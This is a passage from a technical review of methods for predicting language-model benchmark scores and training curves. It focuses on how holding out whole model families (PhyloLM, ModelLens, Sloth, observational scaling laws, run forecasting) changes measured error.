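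If researchers remove every Claude model from the examples and ask GPT-5.5 to predict the score of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.5's training data may still have included information about that model or earlier Claude models. The measured error may therefore be lower than it would be for an unfamiliar family.

Hiding the names removes the most obvious way to use such knowledge, although a distinctive set of scores could still identify a well-known model. Testing only on models released after the predictor's training cutoff rules out memorized scores, but a name such as "Claude" still reveals the family. That advantage is legitimate for a new Claude model, because anyone predicting its scores would also know its name. The name of an unknown developer's first model provides no such information, so GPT-5.5's error without names is the better guide in that case. That error may still be too low, because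 the five similar models in the prompt could include others from the target's family.

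## Predicting a new family before any benchmark is run on it

A predictor is most vulnerable to the family offset when the target model has no scores of its own and the source models include no related models. In that case, there are no data to show whether a new developer's models do better or worse than predicted.

Instead of benchmark scores, some researchers compare the text that models write, some use records of which model descends from which, and some use only a model's published details.

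### A family tree of language models

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations. They asked 111 open models and 45 closed ones to continue short fragments of mathematical web pages or computer code. In the setting they chose, each model continues 128 fragments, 32 times per fragment. The method compares only the first four characters of each continuation, so it also works for models that split text into different tokens.

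The similarity of two models is

*S* = Σ *P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ *P*₁² × Σ *P*₂²),

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the shares of the two models' continuations that begin with a particular four characters. The sums run over all the fragments and all the continuations. Identical shares give a similarity of 1, and models with no continuation in common have a similarity of 0.

Suppose there is only one fragment. The first model continues it with "blue" 80% of the time and "grey" 20%, and the second with "blue" 60% and "grey" 40%. Their similarity is 0.94. A third model that writes "dark" 90% of the time and "blue" 10% has a similarity of 0.11 to the first. Yax and colleagues turn similarities into distances by taking −log *S*, then build a family tree from the distances using neighbour joining, a standard algorithm. For five descendants of Mistral 7B whose history is public, the tree from the mathematical fragments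 matched that history exactly. The tree from the code fragments had the right branches but the wrong root.

The same similarities can predict benchmark scores. Yax and colleagues compressed each model's similarities to the other models into 15 numbers and used logistic regression to predict the score on each of six benchmarks from these numbers. The target model has to write about 4,000 very short continuations, which takes roughly a tenth of the tokens that MMLU needs, but it answers no benchmark questions.

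Across the six benchmarks and two kinds of fragment, the correlation between predicted and true scores averaged 0.68. Yax and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each family, to check that the method did more than tell strong families from weak ones. These correlations averaged 0.64 but varied widely. The table shows them for MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

| Family | Models | MMLU, maths fragments | MMLU, code fragments | HellaSwag, maths fragments | HellaSwag, code fragments |
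|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Qwen | 18 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Mistral | 14 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| GPT | 12 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Pythia | 11 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Gemma | 8 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| OPT | 8 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Falcon | 6 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Bloom | 5 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
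| All | 103 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

With so few models per family, chance can account for some of the variation. The values for Pythia and OPT on MMLU are probably low because these older models score close to the 25% that guessing gives on four-option questions, which leaves almost no differences to predict.

A correlation within one family doesn't reveal a family offset. If three relatives score 50%, 60% and 70% and the predictions are 30%, 40% and 50%, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is 20 points too low. The correlation over all models does fall when families have different offsets, but it is unaffected by any error that all the predictions share. Yax and colleagues report correlations rather than errors in points, so their results can't show how far off a prediction for a new family would be.

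### What PhyloLM held out

The paper describes the test in two incompatible ways. In the methods section, Yax and colleagues write that they trained the regression on all families but one and tested it on the excluded family, because scores can be highly correlated within a family. The caption of the main results figure also mentions leaving one family out. But the captions of two detailed figures in the appendix use the same name for a regression trained on all models except the target, which would leave other models from the target's family in the training set.

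The methods section describes the design more fully and gives a reason for it, so its description is more likely to be correct. But the text alone isn't enough to be sure, and the average correlation of 0.68 is uncertain evidence about unseen families.

The family boundaries are also unclear. Models are mostly grouped by their base model, so Dolly, a fine-tune of Pythia, counts as Pythia. The results combine all 21 Llama models into one family, but the list of models splits them into four groups by version and size. If the regression used the narrower groups, models based on Llama 2 13B could have helped it predict those based on Llama 2 7B.

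Later work on the same six benchmarks achieved much higher correlations, but with random splits. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes each model by the probabilities it assigns to 10,000 fixed texts. A ridge regression on these probabilities predicted the scores of 996 models with correlations between 0.935 and 0.972. Each model's prediction came from a regression fitted on a random four fifths of the others.

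Many of those models have very close relatives in the collection. The nearest neighbour of Llama 3 8B is practically identical to it, and nine of its ten nearest neighbours have Llama 3 in their names. The paper lists as a limitation that such near-copies may make prediction easier. Its correlations therefore can't show that the newer method is better than PhyloLM at predicting an unfamiliar family. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026), which extends the approach to answers given a prompt, also splits the data by model, with 388 models for fitting and 97 for testing.

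Such trees may be more useful for designing a family test than for predicting scores. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds one from distances between models' responses. The tree generally recovers known lines of descent, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3, without using release dates. A similar tree could show whether a supposedly new family is closely related to a source model with a different name.

### Records of ancestry

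Other predictors rely directly on a model's relatives. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* tests two of them on models from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the parents listed on each model's Hugging Face page. The simpler method, lineage averaging, predicts a model's result on a question by averaging the results of its parents and other close relatives.

The other method gives every model a vector *m* and every question a vector *x*, and it estimates the probability of a right answer from their product:

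*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*·*x*)).

To fit the vectors, it minimises the prediction error on known results plus a small penalty on large vectors. A further penalty, proportional to

Σ *A*ᵤᵥ |*m*ᵤ − *m*ᵥ|²,

pulls related models together. *A*ᵤᵥ is 1 if one of the two models is a direct descendant of the other and 0 otherwise. A new fine-tune without any results therefore gets a vector close to its parent's. A similar penalty pulls together questions with similar wording.

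The table shows the correlation between predicted and true performance for both methods and for a neural network that uses a model's architecture, size and type (fine-tuned, merged or other) but not its ancestry.

| Method | 200 test models of many kinds | 18 test models from the Qwen2.5-7B family |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors with lineage penalty | 0.579 | 0.719 |
| Lineage averaging | 0.523 | 0.367 |
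| Neural network without lineage | 0.256 | 0.460 |

The abstract describes the gain as up to 7–10 percentage points, but the differences from the neural network here are 32 and 26 points. Lineage probably accounts for much of the gain on the mixed set, because averaging relatives' results, with no other information, gives twice the network's correlation.

Averaging does much worse within the Qwen2.5-7B family, where all the models share an origin and the predictor has to distinguish between them. On IFEval, averaging has a correlation of 0.175, compared with 0.702 for the vectors. Relatives' results are very useful for predicting a family's general level but less useful for predicting what a particular fine-tune has changed, and fine-tuning seems to change instruction following a great deal.

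Lineage averaging cannot work for a model without known ancestors. In the other method, if the model has no scores and no links, only the penalty on large vectors affects its vector, pulling it towards zero. The predicted chance of a right answer then approaches 50% on every question, whether the model is weak or strong. The paper acknowledges that the method is less effective for new architectures without a clear lineage.

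Of the 200 mixed test models, 80 are base models or have incomplete lineage data. The paper does not report a separate correlation for these 80, and even if it did, the figure could be too optimistic for a new base model. Lineage links work in both directions, so the prediction for a base model in the test set can use data from its own fine-tunes, which don't exist yet when a new base model is released.

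### Thirteen families at once

The largest leave-one-family-out test that uses no scores from the held-out family is in an appendix to *MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing models. Cai, Mo and colleagues collected 1.62 million published results on 9,600 datasets for about 47,000 models, including language, vision and speech models. Their system, ModelLens, ranks models for a dataset without running any of them.

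ModelLens gives each model a score equal to

(general strength + fit to the dataset) / *T*.

The first term depends only on the model's size and family. The second also uses the model's name and description, the dataset's description, the type of task and the measure of performance, such as accuracy. *T* is a learned constant that doesn't affect the order of the models. The scores have no units, so ModelLens predicts which models will do better, but not how many points each will get.

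During training, the system also learns a separate vector for each model, but these vectors are useless for a new model. Cai and colleagues therefore replaced them with a shared "unknown" vector 10% of the time, so that the system would learn to predict without them.

For the family test, Cai and colleagues removed 13 families at once: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Phi, DeepSeek, Yi, Falcon, Granite, Aya, OLMo, Zephyr and Solar. These families supplied 4,943 test models with 364,517 results. Cai and colleagues divided the results into 19,850 tasks, each for one dataset and one measure, and ModelLens had to rank the test models in each task.

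This is a harder test than leave-one-family-out validation. Someone predicting the first Qwen models would normally have results for Llama and Mistral, but here those were missing too. The test removes most of the leading open language models of 2023–2025, so the held-out models differ from the rest in generation as well as family.

Some related models may still have been in the training data under other family names, as in Smola's tests. Zephyr is a fine-tune of Mistral 7B but counts as a separate family, which suggests that the labels partly follow model names.

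### How much of the ranking survived

Cai and colleagues focus on NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which measures the quality of the first ten places in a ranking. Each model has a relevance *r*, which is higher for better models, and places near the top count more:

DCG = *r*₁/log₂2 + *r*₂/log₂3 + … + *r*₁₀/log₂11.

Here *r*₁ is the relevance of the model in first place, and so on. Dividing the DCG by the DCG of the ideal order gives NDCG@10, which is 1 for a perfect top ten.

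The next table compares two versions of ModelLens, one trained without the 13 families and one trained on all the data. Hit@10 is the share of tasks in which the best model is among the first ten. Measures with a cut-off cover only tasks with at least as many models as the cut-off.

| Measure | Trained without the 13 families | Trained on all families | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@10 | 0.723 | 0.761 | −0.037 |
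| Hit@10 | 0.775 | 0.767 | +0.008 |
| NDCG@30 | 0.748 | 0.849 | −0.102 |
| Hit@50 | 0.668 | 0.848 | −0.180 |
| Weighted Kendall's tau | −0.075 | 0.157 | −0.233 |

Cai and colleagues conclude from the small change in NDCG@10 that top-ranking quality is "largely preserved". They argue that the system still finds the right group of strong models and only misorders those that are nearly equal, which matters less to someone who wants a shortlist.

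An NDCG@10 of 0.723 is weak evidence for this, because poor rankings can also score high. If a task has ten models with relevances from 10 down to 1, a random order averages 0.83, and even the reverse of the correct order scores 0.67. These values depend on how a study defines relevance and on the number of models in the task, but a random order always averages above zero.

In the same paper's main experiments, Cai and colleagues ranked newly released models by number of downloads. This ranking had an NDCG@10 of 0.858 but a weighted tau of −0.296, which is worse than random. On new datasets, the same rule had an NDCG@10 of 0.707 and a tau of −0.104.

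The change of 0.037 is therefore hard to interpret without the NDCG@10 of a random order on the same tasks. If a random order scored 0.70, for example, training on all families would improve on chance by about 0.06, and removing the 13 families would eliminate more than 60% of that improvement.

Hit@10 has a similar problem. The tasks contain about 18 models on average, so a shortlist of ten often includes more than half the candidates. Larger tasks are more informative. In 33% of tasks with at least 50 models, the system left the best model out of its top 50 when it had not trained on the 13 families, compared with 15% when it had. This is a substantial loss for a tool meant to produce shortlists from thousands of models.

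Weighted Kendall's tau measures the whole ranking but gives more weight to mistakes near the top. Its fall from 0.157 to −0.075 means the weighted share of pairs in the wrong order rose from about 42% to 54%, so on average ModelLens ranked the unseen families no better than chance.

Tau and NDCG@10 also cover different tasks. Tau includes tasks with fewer than ten models, and according to the paper's general description of its measures, these small tasks get more weight in the average. The two results could therefore differ partly because of task size, which weakens the argument that the system loses only the finer details of the order.

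### A comparison model trained on the answers

The version trained on all families is not a fair comparison for measuring the family gap, because its training data probably included most, if not all, of the results in the family test. Cai and colleagues describe it as their standard model, trained on the full data including the modern families, and their standard training set contains 1.27 million of the 1.62 million results.

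The differences in the table thus exaggerate the family gap, because they compare prediction for unseen families with something closer to recall. A fairer comparison model would train on other models from the 13 families but not on the test models' results. It should also train on as much data as the model that never saw those families, since removing them took away about 22% of the results.

The exaggeration affects the changes but not the tau of −0.075, so ModelLens failed to beat chance on this average regardless of what the comparison model had seen.

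The comparison model also did surprisingly badly, with a tau of only 0.157 on tasks whose answers it had probably trained on. By contrast, ModelLens reached 0.868 in another test, where it filled in hidden results on 2,967 datasets. Many of the family-test tasks may contain models too similar to rank reliably. If so, a tau near zero would be weaker evidence about unseen families than it seems.

Another experiment in the paper roughly shows how well ModelLens performs when a model's relatives can remain in the training data. On 375 newly released models, held out by date, ModelLens had a weighted tau of 0.402, compared with 0.055 for ranking by size alone. The models and tasks differ from those in the family test, so the difference between the two ModelLens taus does not measure the effect of holding out a family.

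### Why Yi seemed easy and DeepSeek hard

The results differ widely between families. The table covers the nine families that appear in at least 100 tasks. A task counts for a family if it includes at least one of that family's models, so one task can count for several families.

| Family | Tasks | NDCG@10, without → with the 13 families | Change | Weighted tau, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
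| Yi | 8,404 | 0.737 → 0.735 | +0.001 | −0.099 → 0.006 |
| Granite | 11,654 | 0.751 → 0.764 | −0.013 | −0.126 → 0.134 |
| Phi | 1,501 | 0.799 → 0.870 | −0.071 | 0.187 → 0.592 |
| Llama | 2,277 | 0.786 → 0.870 | −0.084 | 0.135 → 0.568 |
| Mistral | 5,103 | 0.758 → 0.846 | −0.088 | 0.134 → 0.327 |
| Qwen | 3,262 | 0.680 → 0.805 | −0.125 | 0.089 → 0.502 |
| Gemma | 2,725 | 0.642 → 0.783 | −0.141 | 0.073 → 0.500 |
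| OLMo | 195 | 0.612 → 0.773 | −0.161 | 0.359 → 0.244 |
| DeepSeek | 253 | 0.607 → 0.775 | −0.168 | −0.050 → 0.592 |

The first figure in each pair is for training without the 13 families, and the second is for training with them. The change column gives the loss from removing them.

Cai and colleagues suggest that Yi and Granite models resemble older ones, so the system can rank them almost as well without having trained on them. For Yi, the small difference may instead arise because even the version trained on all families had a tau no better than chance on these tasks, so leaving Yi out could hardly lower its accuracy. Smola's result for BenchPress had the same problem, since R² was equally low on both splits. For Granite, tau fell from 0.134 to −0.126, which does not suggest that its models are easy to predict.

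These two families also dominate the overall averages, because Yi appears in 42% of the tasks and Granite in 59%. With all 13 families weighted equally, the average loss in NDCG@10 is 0.090, more than twice the overall loss of 0.037. Tau was still positive for ten of the 13 families, including Llama and Qwen, when each was left out of training. ModelLens could therefore rank models within most unseen families to some extent, though much less well than the version trained on all the data.

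The DeepSeek result can't isolate the effect of leaving DeepSeek models out of the training data, because its 253 tasks can also include Qwen, Llama and other models whose families are missing too. Cai and colleagues attribute the large losses for DeepSeek, OLMo, Gemma and Qwen to architectures or training data unlike those of older models, but they didn't test this explanation. Removing one family at a time would compare families more directly.

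The test also covers only part of the family offset. Adding up the task counts for all 13 families gives an average of only 1.8 families per task. Many tasks therefore rank models within a single family, where a shared offset doesn't affect the order. When a task includes several families, only the differences between their offsets matter. The test doesn't show how well a buyer could compare a new family's first model with established ones, because none of these tasks includes models from the training families.

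Cai and colleagues may have made the rankings worse than necessary by keeping a vector for each removed family without giving the system any results from which to learn it. These untrained vectors still enter both terms of the ModelLens score, so they can arbitrarily raise or lower the scores of a whole family. Cai and colleagues wanted to test whether size and descriptions could make up for an uninformative family label. For practical use, a trained "unknown family" vector, like the one they use for unknown models, might work better.

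A new family may also arrive with a new benchmark. In 6,744 of the tasks, removing the 13 families left no training results for the task's dataset and measure. The loss in NDCG@10 was 0.045 on these tasks and 0.034 on the others. Cai and colleagues take this small difference as a sign that unfamiliar datasets add little to the difficulty of unfamiliar families. The difference is larger with a longer shortlist, where NDCG@30 fell by 0.188 on the new datasets and by 0.101 on the familiar ones. Results from older models on the same benchmark therefore seem to help, at least in larger tasks.

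## Forecasting from model size and training curves

Developers often want to forecast a model's score before training it. They can't test the model yet, so they have to base the forecast on its planned size and amount of training data. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to existing models, that converts these two quantities into a predicted score. Once training has begun, the early part of the training curve provides further information.

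### Why one curve does not fit every family

Researchers often combine model size and the amount of training data into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For most language models, this is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

Suppose three models in the Alder family, trained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, score 40%, 50% and 60%. Models in the Birch family, trained on better data, score 52%, 62% and 72% with the same amounts of compute. A line fitted to the Alder models underestimates every Birch model by 12 points, which is the family offset. One known Birch model is enough to correct the line if both families gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. If Birch gains 14 points instead, the slope is also wrong,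 and correcting it takes at least two Birch models.

There is some evidence that slopes are often similar across model families. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data on 485 models, mainly to predict their loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). They found that families scale differently, but that one model with the target's architecture, combined with scaling parameters from other families, is often enough to make a prediction.

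Benchmark scores are less regular than losses. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance relates to loss. A linear law, fitted after transforming the scores, fit closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. A scaling law can therefore fail even within the model family it was fitted on.

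### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way to use many families at once. They split the scaling law into two steps:

capability = *θ*_f log(compute) + *ν*_f,

logit(score) = *β* × capability + *α*.

The slope *θ*_f and the level *ν*_f differ between families, while *β* and *α* are the same for all families. Families therefore differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into capability, and two models with the same capability should get the same score on a new task, even if they come from different families. In the full version, capability consists of three numbers, each with its own slope and level.

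Ruan and colleagues measured capability with the principal components of standard benchmark scores. For 77 base models from 21 families, three components explained about 97% of the variance in scores. Within families that used a consistent training recipe, the first component followed the logarithm of compute closely, with an R² above 0.9.

For a new family, *θ*_f and *ν*_f are unknown. Ruan and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating capability from the target's own scores on the standard benchmarks. For example, they used GPT-4's scores on tests such as MMLU to predict its results on agentic tests, even though its training compute isn't public. Their good results therefore don't show that size and data alone are enough to predict a new family's results.

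In their main test, of capability extrapolation, Ruan and colleagues fitted their scaling law on 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the performance of 30 models trained with more. The fitting set included smaller models from the same families as test models, so Llama 2 7B could help predict Llama 2 70B. Even so, on four tasks that earlier work had considered unpredictable from small models, predictions from compute alone were much worse than those from measured capability. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to compute not being comparable across families.

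They also published their fitted laws in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B. The predictions held up well, but the laws had been fitted partly on earlier Llama and Qwen models, and the newer models' own benchmark scores were again available for making the predictions.

### Sloth and its family term

Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet requires a law with fewer unknowns per family. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, assume that all families have the same slopes and differ only in level. Their law first calculates a few skills from the number of parameters *s* and the number of training tokens *t*. Skill *k* is

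*θ*_k = *α*_k + *β*_k1 log *s* + *β*_k2 log *t* + *β*_k3 log *s* log *t*.

The predicted score on a benchmark is then

*γ* + (1 − *γ*) × *g*(*λ*₁*θ*₁ + … + *λ*_d*θ*_d + *b*).

Here *γ* is the score from guessing, *g* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, the *λ* values describe how much the benchmark depends on each skill, and *b* reflects the benchmark's difficulty. Only *α*_k is specific to the family. It captures the effects of everything other than size and token count, such as data quality. With three skills, Sloth needs three numbers per family, whereas fitting a separate level for each of 12 benchmarks would require 12.

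Suppose a test has four answer options and the sum inside the brackets is 0 for a model from an average family. If *g* is the logistic curve, the predicted score is 25 + 75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. For a model from a family whose *α* values raise the sum to 0.5, the predicted score is 71.7%.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth by including a family's smallest model in the fitting data and predicting the family's larger models. They then repeated the test with the two smallest models included. Because the fitting data always contained at least one model from the test family, this was not leave-one-family-out validation. When testing a base family, they removed the corresponding instruction-tuned family from the fitting data, and vice versa. But older generations could remain, so Llama 2 could inform predictions for Llama 3.

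They also tried a version with a single *α* for all families. It was still fitted on the smallest model in each test family but had no family-specific correction, so its errors are the closest available guide to how Sloth would do on an unseen family. The table shows mean absolute errors in points for six families in both tests, averaged over the benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard. All figures are for Sloth with two skills and a learned curve *g*.

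| Family | One member, no family term | One member, family term | Two members, family term |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama | 14.8 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 14.7 | 10.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon | 6.2 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| Yi-1.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Pythia | 1.8 | 7.7 | 3.0 |

The three families with the largest errors in the first column all specialise in code. The leaderboard tests mostly general knowledge, common sense and mathematics, so these models probably score lower than expected from their size and training data. A family term estimated from one small model in the same family accounts for much of this difference, and for StarCoder2 it cuts the error by two thirds.

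The family term makes the forecast much worse for Pythia. Its smallest model has only 70 million parameters, so it probably scores close to chance, where the curve is nearly flat and small deviations have a large effect on the estimated *α*. Suppose a small model should score 28.6% on a four-option test but gets 29.6% by luck. On the logistic curve, that extra point raises the estimated sum by 0.26. For a larger model in the same family that should score 62.5%, the same 0.26 raises the prediction to 67.3%, an error of almost 5 points.

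Adding the second relative reduces the error for all six families, though by only 0.1 points for Yi-1.5. Some of the improvement could come from a change in targets between the last two columns, because the second-smallest model moves from the test data into the fitting data.

### A family with no known members

Sloth cannot estimate a family's *α* values if the fitting data include no model from that family. Maia Polo and colleagues say the main limitation of their predictions is that, in most cases, they require at least one model from the family. One can use a shared value instead, as in the first column of the table, but the forecast then doesn't show how far the new family might be from the average.

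*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, by Maia Polo, Somerstep and others, treats the family terms as random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. For an unseen family, the natural central forecast sets the term to zero, and the fitted spread across families gives the uncertainty. Suppose the term, which is added inside the curve, has a standard deviation of 0.5. A forecast of 62.5% for an average family then has a 95% range of about 45% to 80%, not counting variation among individual models.

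The same distribution helps when one relative is known, because it pulls the estimated term towards zero. The best correction in the error model for family offsets similarly shrinks the average error of the known relatives. Sloth fits its terms without such a penalty, so an unrepresentative small model like Pythia's can distort its estimates more.

Researchers need many model families to estimate how much families differ, and a hundred more Llama models would help little. The proof that the framework's estimates become accurate assumes that the number of families grows while the number of models in each stays fixed. The paper describes its families as a working grouping, not a random sample of possible families, so its intervals may be too narrow for models from a developer with very unusual methods.

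Leave-one-family-out tests of scaling laws are rare, but *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) includes one. It predicts the performance of vision–language models with a law based on capability. It holds out the Qwen3, DeepSeek, Falcon3 and Gemma-2 families in turn and predicts each family's whole curve from the others. Most checkpoints lie close to the predicted curves, and the predicted order of model sizes is largely right, but a few checkpoints deviate noticeably. The paper calls the errors acceptable. Measuring the gap in error between seen and unseen families would also require the errors when the fitting data include other models from the same family. Four families are few for a general claim.

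### Extending a curve from its first part

A developer who has started training can use the model's early results to estimate the family's level. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tests how much this helps. Its predictor, NeuNeu, learns from 144 training runs, which combine six model sizes with 24 sets of training data. For each target, it takes the accuracies from the first 20% of the run and predicts those for the remaining 80%.

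The easiest targets repeat familiar runs with a different random seed, so they are close to duplicates. The hardest are Pythia models and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which mixes the usual transformer design with recurrent layers. Two conventional scaling laws, a logistic curve from loss to accuracy and a curve that allows a break, had about four times as much error on these unseen families as on the repeated runs. Both were given the target's true future loss, so all of their error came from converting loss to accuracy.

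NeuNeu had the lowest error in every condition. It starts from the target model's own accuracies, so an offset between families affects its predictions much less than those of a fixed curve. The fourfold increase in error for the conventional laws can't be attributed to model family alone. The models used for fitting had between 90 million and 1 billion parameters, while Pythia goes up to 12 billion, so the test changes model size as well as training data and sometimes architecture.

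### Three ways to hold out training runs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested in more detail what related runs contribute. They collected 682 public training runs and asked forecasters to predict the rest of each run from its first 20%. The forecasters predicted losses and rewards during training, not benchmark scores, so the error sizes don't carry over to benchmark prediction. But the study shows how much a predictor can depend on related runs even when it sees the start of the run it is predicting.

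Here, a family consists of runs from the same sweep, a series in which researchers vary a few settings, such as the learning rate or model size. Zhao and colleagues replace every number in each run's name with a placeholder, then group runs whose names match into one sweep family. Where names aren't available, they compare the runs' settings instead.

They fitted predictors under three conditions:

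- **Sweep seen:** other runs from the target's sweep are in the fitting data.
- **Sweep held out:** the target's whole sweep family is missing, but other sweeps from the same project can remain.
- **Source held out:** all runs from the target's source are missing. An organisation's pretraining and fine-tuning runs count as separate sources.

Holding out the source comes closest of the three to removing a developer, although the developer's fine-tuning runs may remain when its pretraining runs are missing.

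To combine results from different kinds of curve, Zhao and colleagues compare each forecast with a simple rule that repeats the last observed value. They measure the mean absolute error at eight later points of the run and calculate

ratio = error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value.

The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that matches the simple rule and negative for a worse one. If a forecaster has a ratio of 0.25 on one run and 1.5 on another, the geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61 and the skill is 0.39. Zhao and colleagues average the runs within each source first, so that every source counts equally.

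### NCPL with and without the target's sweep

NCPL is a neural network that uses a run's numerical settings to predict how the run will deviate from a fitted scaling law. Zhao and colleagues retrained it for each condition. The table shows its mean absolute error in predicting loss on each of the five sources of pretraining and fine-tuning runs.

| Source | Last value | Sweep seen | Sweep held out | Source held out |
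|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, pretraining | 0.533 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.303 |
| DCLM, pretraining | 0.495 | 0.152 | 0.384 | 0.328 |
| OLMoE, pretraining | 0.575 | 0.234 | 0.513 | 0.435 |
| Marin, fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.032 |
| Open-R1, fine-tuning | 0.108 | 0.082 | 0.191 | 0.094 |
| **Skill score** | 0 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Skill falls from 0.79 to 0.28 without the target's sweep, then rises to 0.46 when the rest of the source is removed too. This rise would be surprising if related runs help, but Zhao and colleagues found that most of it is noise from retraining. For DCLM, OLMoE and Open-R1, removing the sweeps had already removed every run from the source, so NCPL trained on exactly the same data in the last two columns. Its error on Open-R1 still differed by a factor of two. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the two versions' errors on these three sources, overall skill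 was almost the same, at 0.37 without the sweep family and 0.39 without the whole source.

The fall from 0.79 is much larger than this noise. Even with the averaged figures, NCPL's error relative to the simple rule is about three times as large without the target's sweep. Some of this increase may come from having less training data, because removing the test runs' sweep families took away 1,654 of the 2,017 runs that a predictor like NCPL would otherwise have learned from. A control that removed the same number of runs at random would separate this effect from that of losing related runs.

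The condition also determines whether NCPL seems better than LC-PFN, a network trained to extend learning curves in general, which uses no past runs from these projects. LC-PFN's skill is 0.62 in all three conditions. On the same targets, NCPL was ahead by 0.17 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.22) when its training data included runs from the sweep, and behind by 0.34 (0.25 to 0.44) when they did not. With the source held out, it was behind by 0.16 (0.10 to 0.23).

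### Which method wins on Marin's runs

Zhao and colleagues also tested two simple regressors on pretraining runs from Marin, an open project that publishes its training logs. One finds the past runs whose early curves look most like the target's and predicts a similar continuation. The other uses the average shape of all the past curves. The language model in the comparison, Claude Opus 5, gets the target's early curve, settings, description and code, but no data from other runs. The table shows mean absolute errors in loss.

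| Forecaster | Sweep seen | Sweep held out | Source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour regressor | 0.105 | 0.165 | 0.354 |
| Average-shape regressor | 0.182 | 0.183 | 0.188 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

The better regressor's error rises from 0.105 to 0.165 and then to 0.188. A random split would usually leave other runs of the target's sweep in the fitting data, so it would favour the regressor, while both stricter tests favour Claude. The reversal is less certain than NCPL's, because Claude's 95% interval (0.106 to 0.200) overlaps the better regressor's intervals in all three conditions.

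The figures 0.105, 0.165 and 0.188 also come from two different methods. The nearest-neighbour regressor is better in the first two conditions and the average-shape regressor is better in the third. Someone who chose the nearest-neighbour regressor for its results on familiar sweeps would have an error of 0.354 on a new source, more than three times the original 0.105. The average-shape regressor's error hardly changes, since it never relied on close relatives. Picking the better regressor after seeing the results makes the trained methods look more robust than they are. Claude has a similar advantage, because it was the best of the language models on these runs.

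Claude's error is the same in every column because Zhao and colleagues removed runs only from the regressors' data. Claude's training data may have included Marin's public logs, so the comparison doesn't show how accurately it would predict results for a project absent from that data.

Seeing related past runs also helps language models. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a keyword search to find such runs and added their complete curves to the prompt of GPT-5.6 Luna. This cut its error by 46% when the search excluded the target's sweep family. When the search could return runs from that family, the reduction was 72%, leaving about half the error that remained without them.

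Other trained predictors did much better than NCPL on held-out sweeps. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 918 public runs, and it reached an average skill of 0.66 on the pretraining and fine-tuning targets. They removed the test runs' sweep families from the training data, but a broader search for shared families and aliases still linked 462 of the 918 runs to a test run. The result is therefore weaker evidence about unseen sweeps than the term "held-out" suggests.

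A later test avoids some of this overlap by using 129 runs that new owners created after Zhao and colleagues had trained the fine-tuned model. That model had a skill of 0.72 on these runs, compared with 0.74 for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.64 for LC-PFN. A regressor built from decision trees and trained on the benchmark's own training runs did best, with 0.76. Trained predictors can therefore work well on runs by new owners, although a new owner may still use a familiar model and training recipe.

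## Choices that change the measured family gap

The measured family gap depends on how researchers set up the test, as well as on how unusual the held-out families are. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, use one of the smallest set-ups, predicting how well 15 models perform as banking agents from their scores on ordinary benchmarks. The table compares this design with seven others.

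| Study | What the predictor sees of the target | Definition of a family | Families removed at once | Measure | Family gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues | Answers to 10% of the questions | Leaderboard's label | One | Root mean squared error | Almost none for the best method |
| Smola | Scores on five benchmarks | Name, organisation or developer | One | R² | From none to large |
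| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Half of its known scores | Provider | One | Median error | Unclear |
| Cai and colleagues | Name, size and description | Label, partly by name | Thirteen | NDCG@10, weighted tau | Small or large, depending on the measure |
| Yax and colleagues | Short text continuations | Mostly base model | Probably one | Correlation | Not measured |
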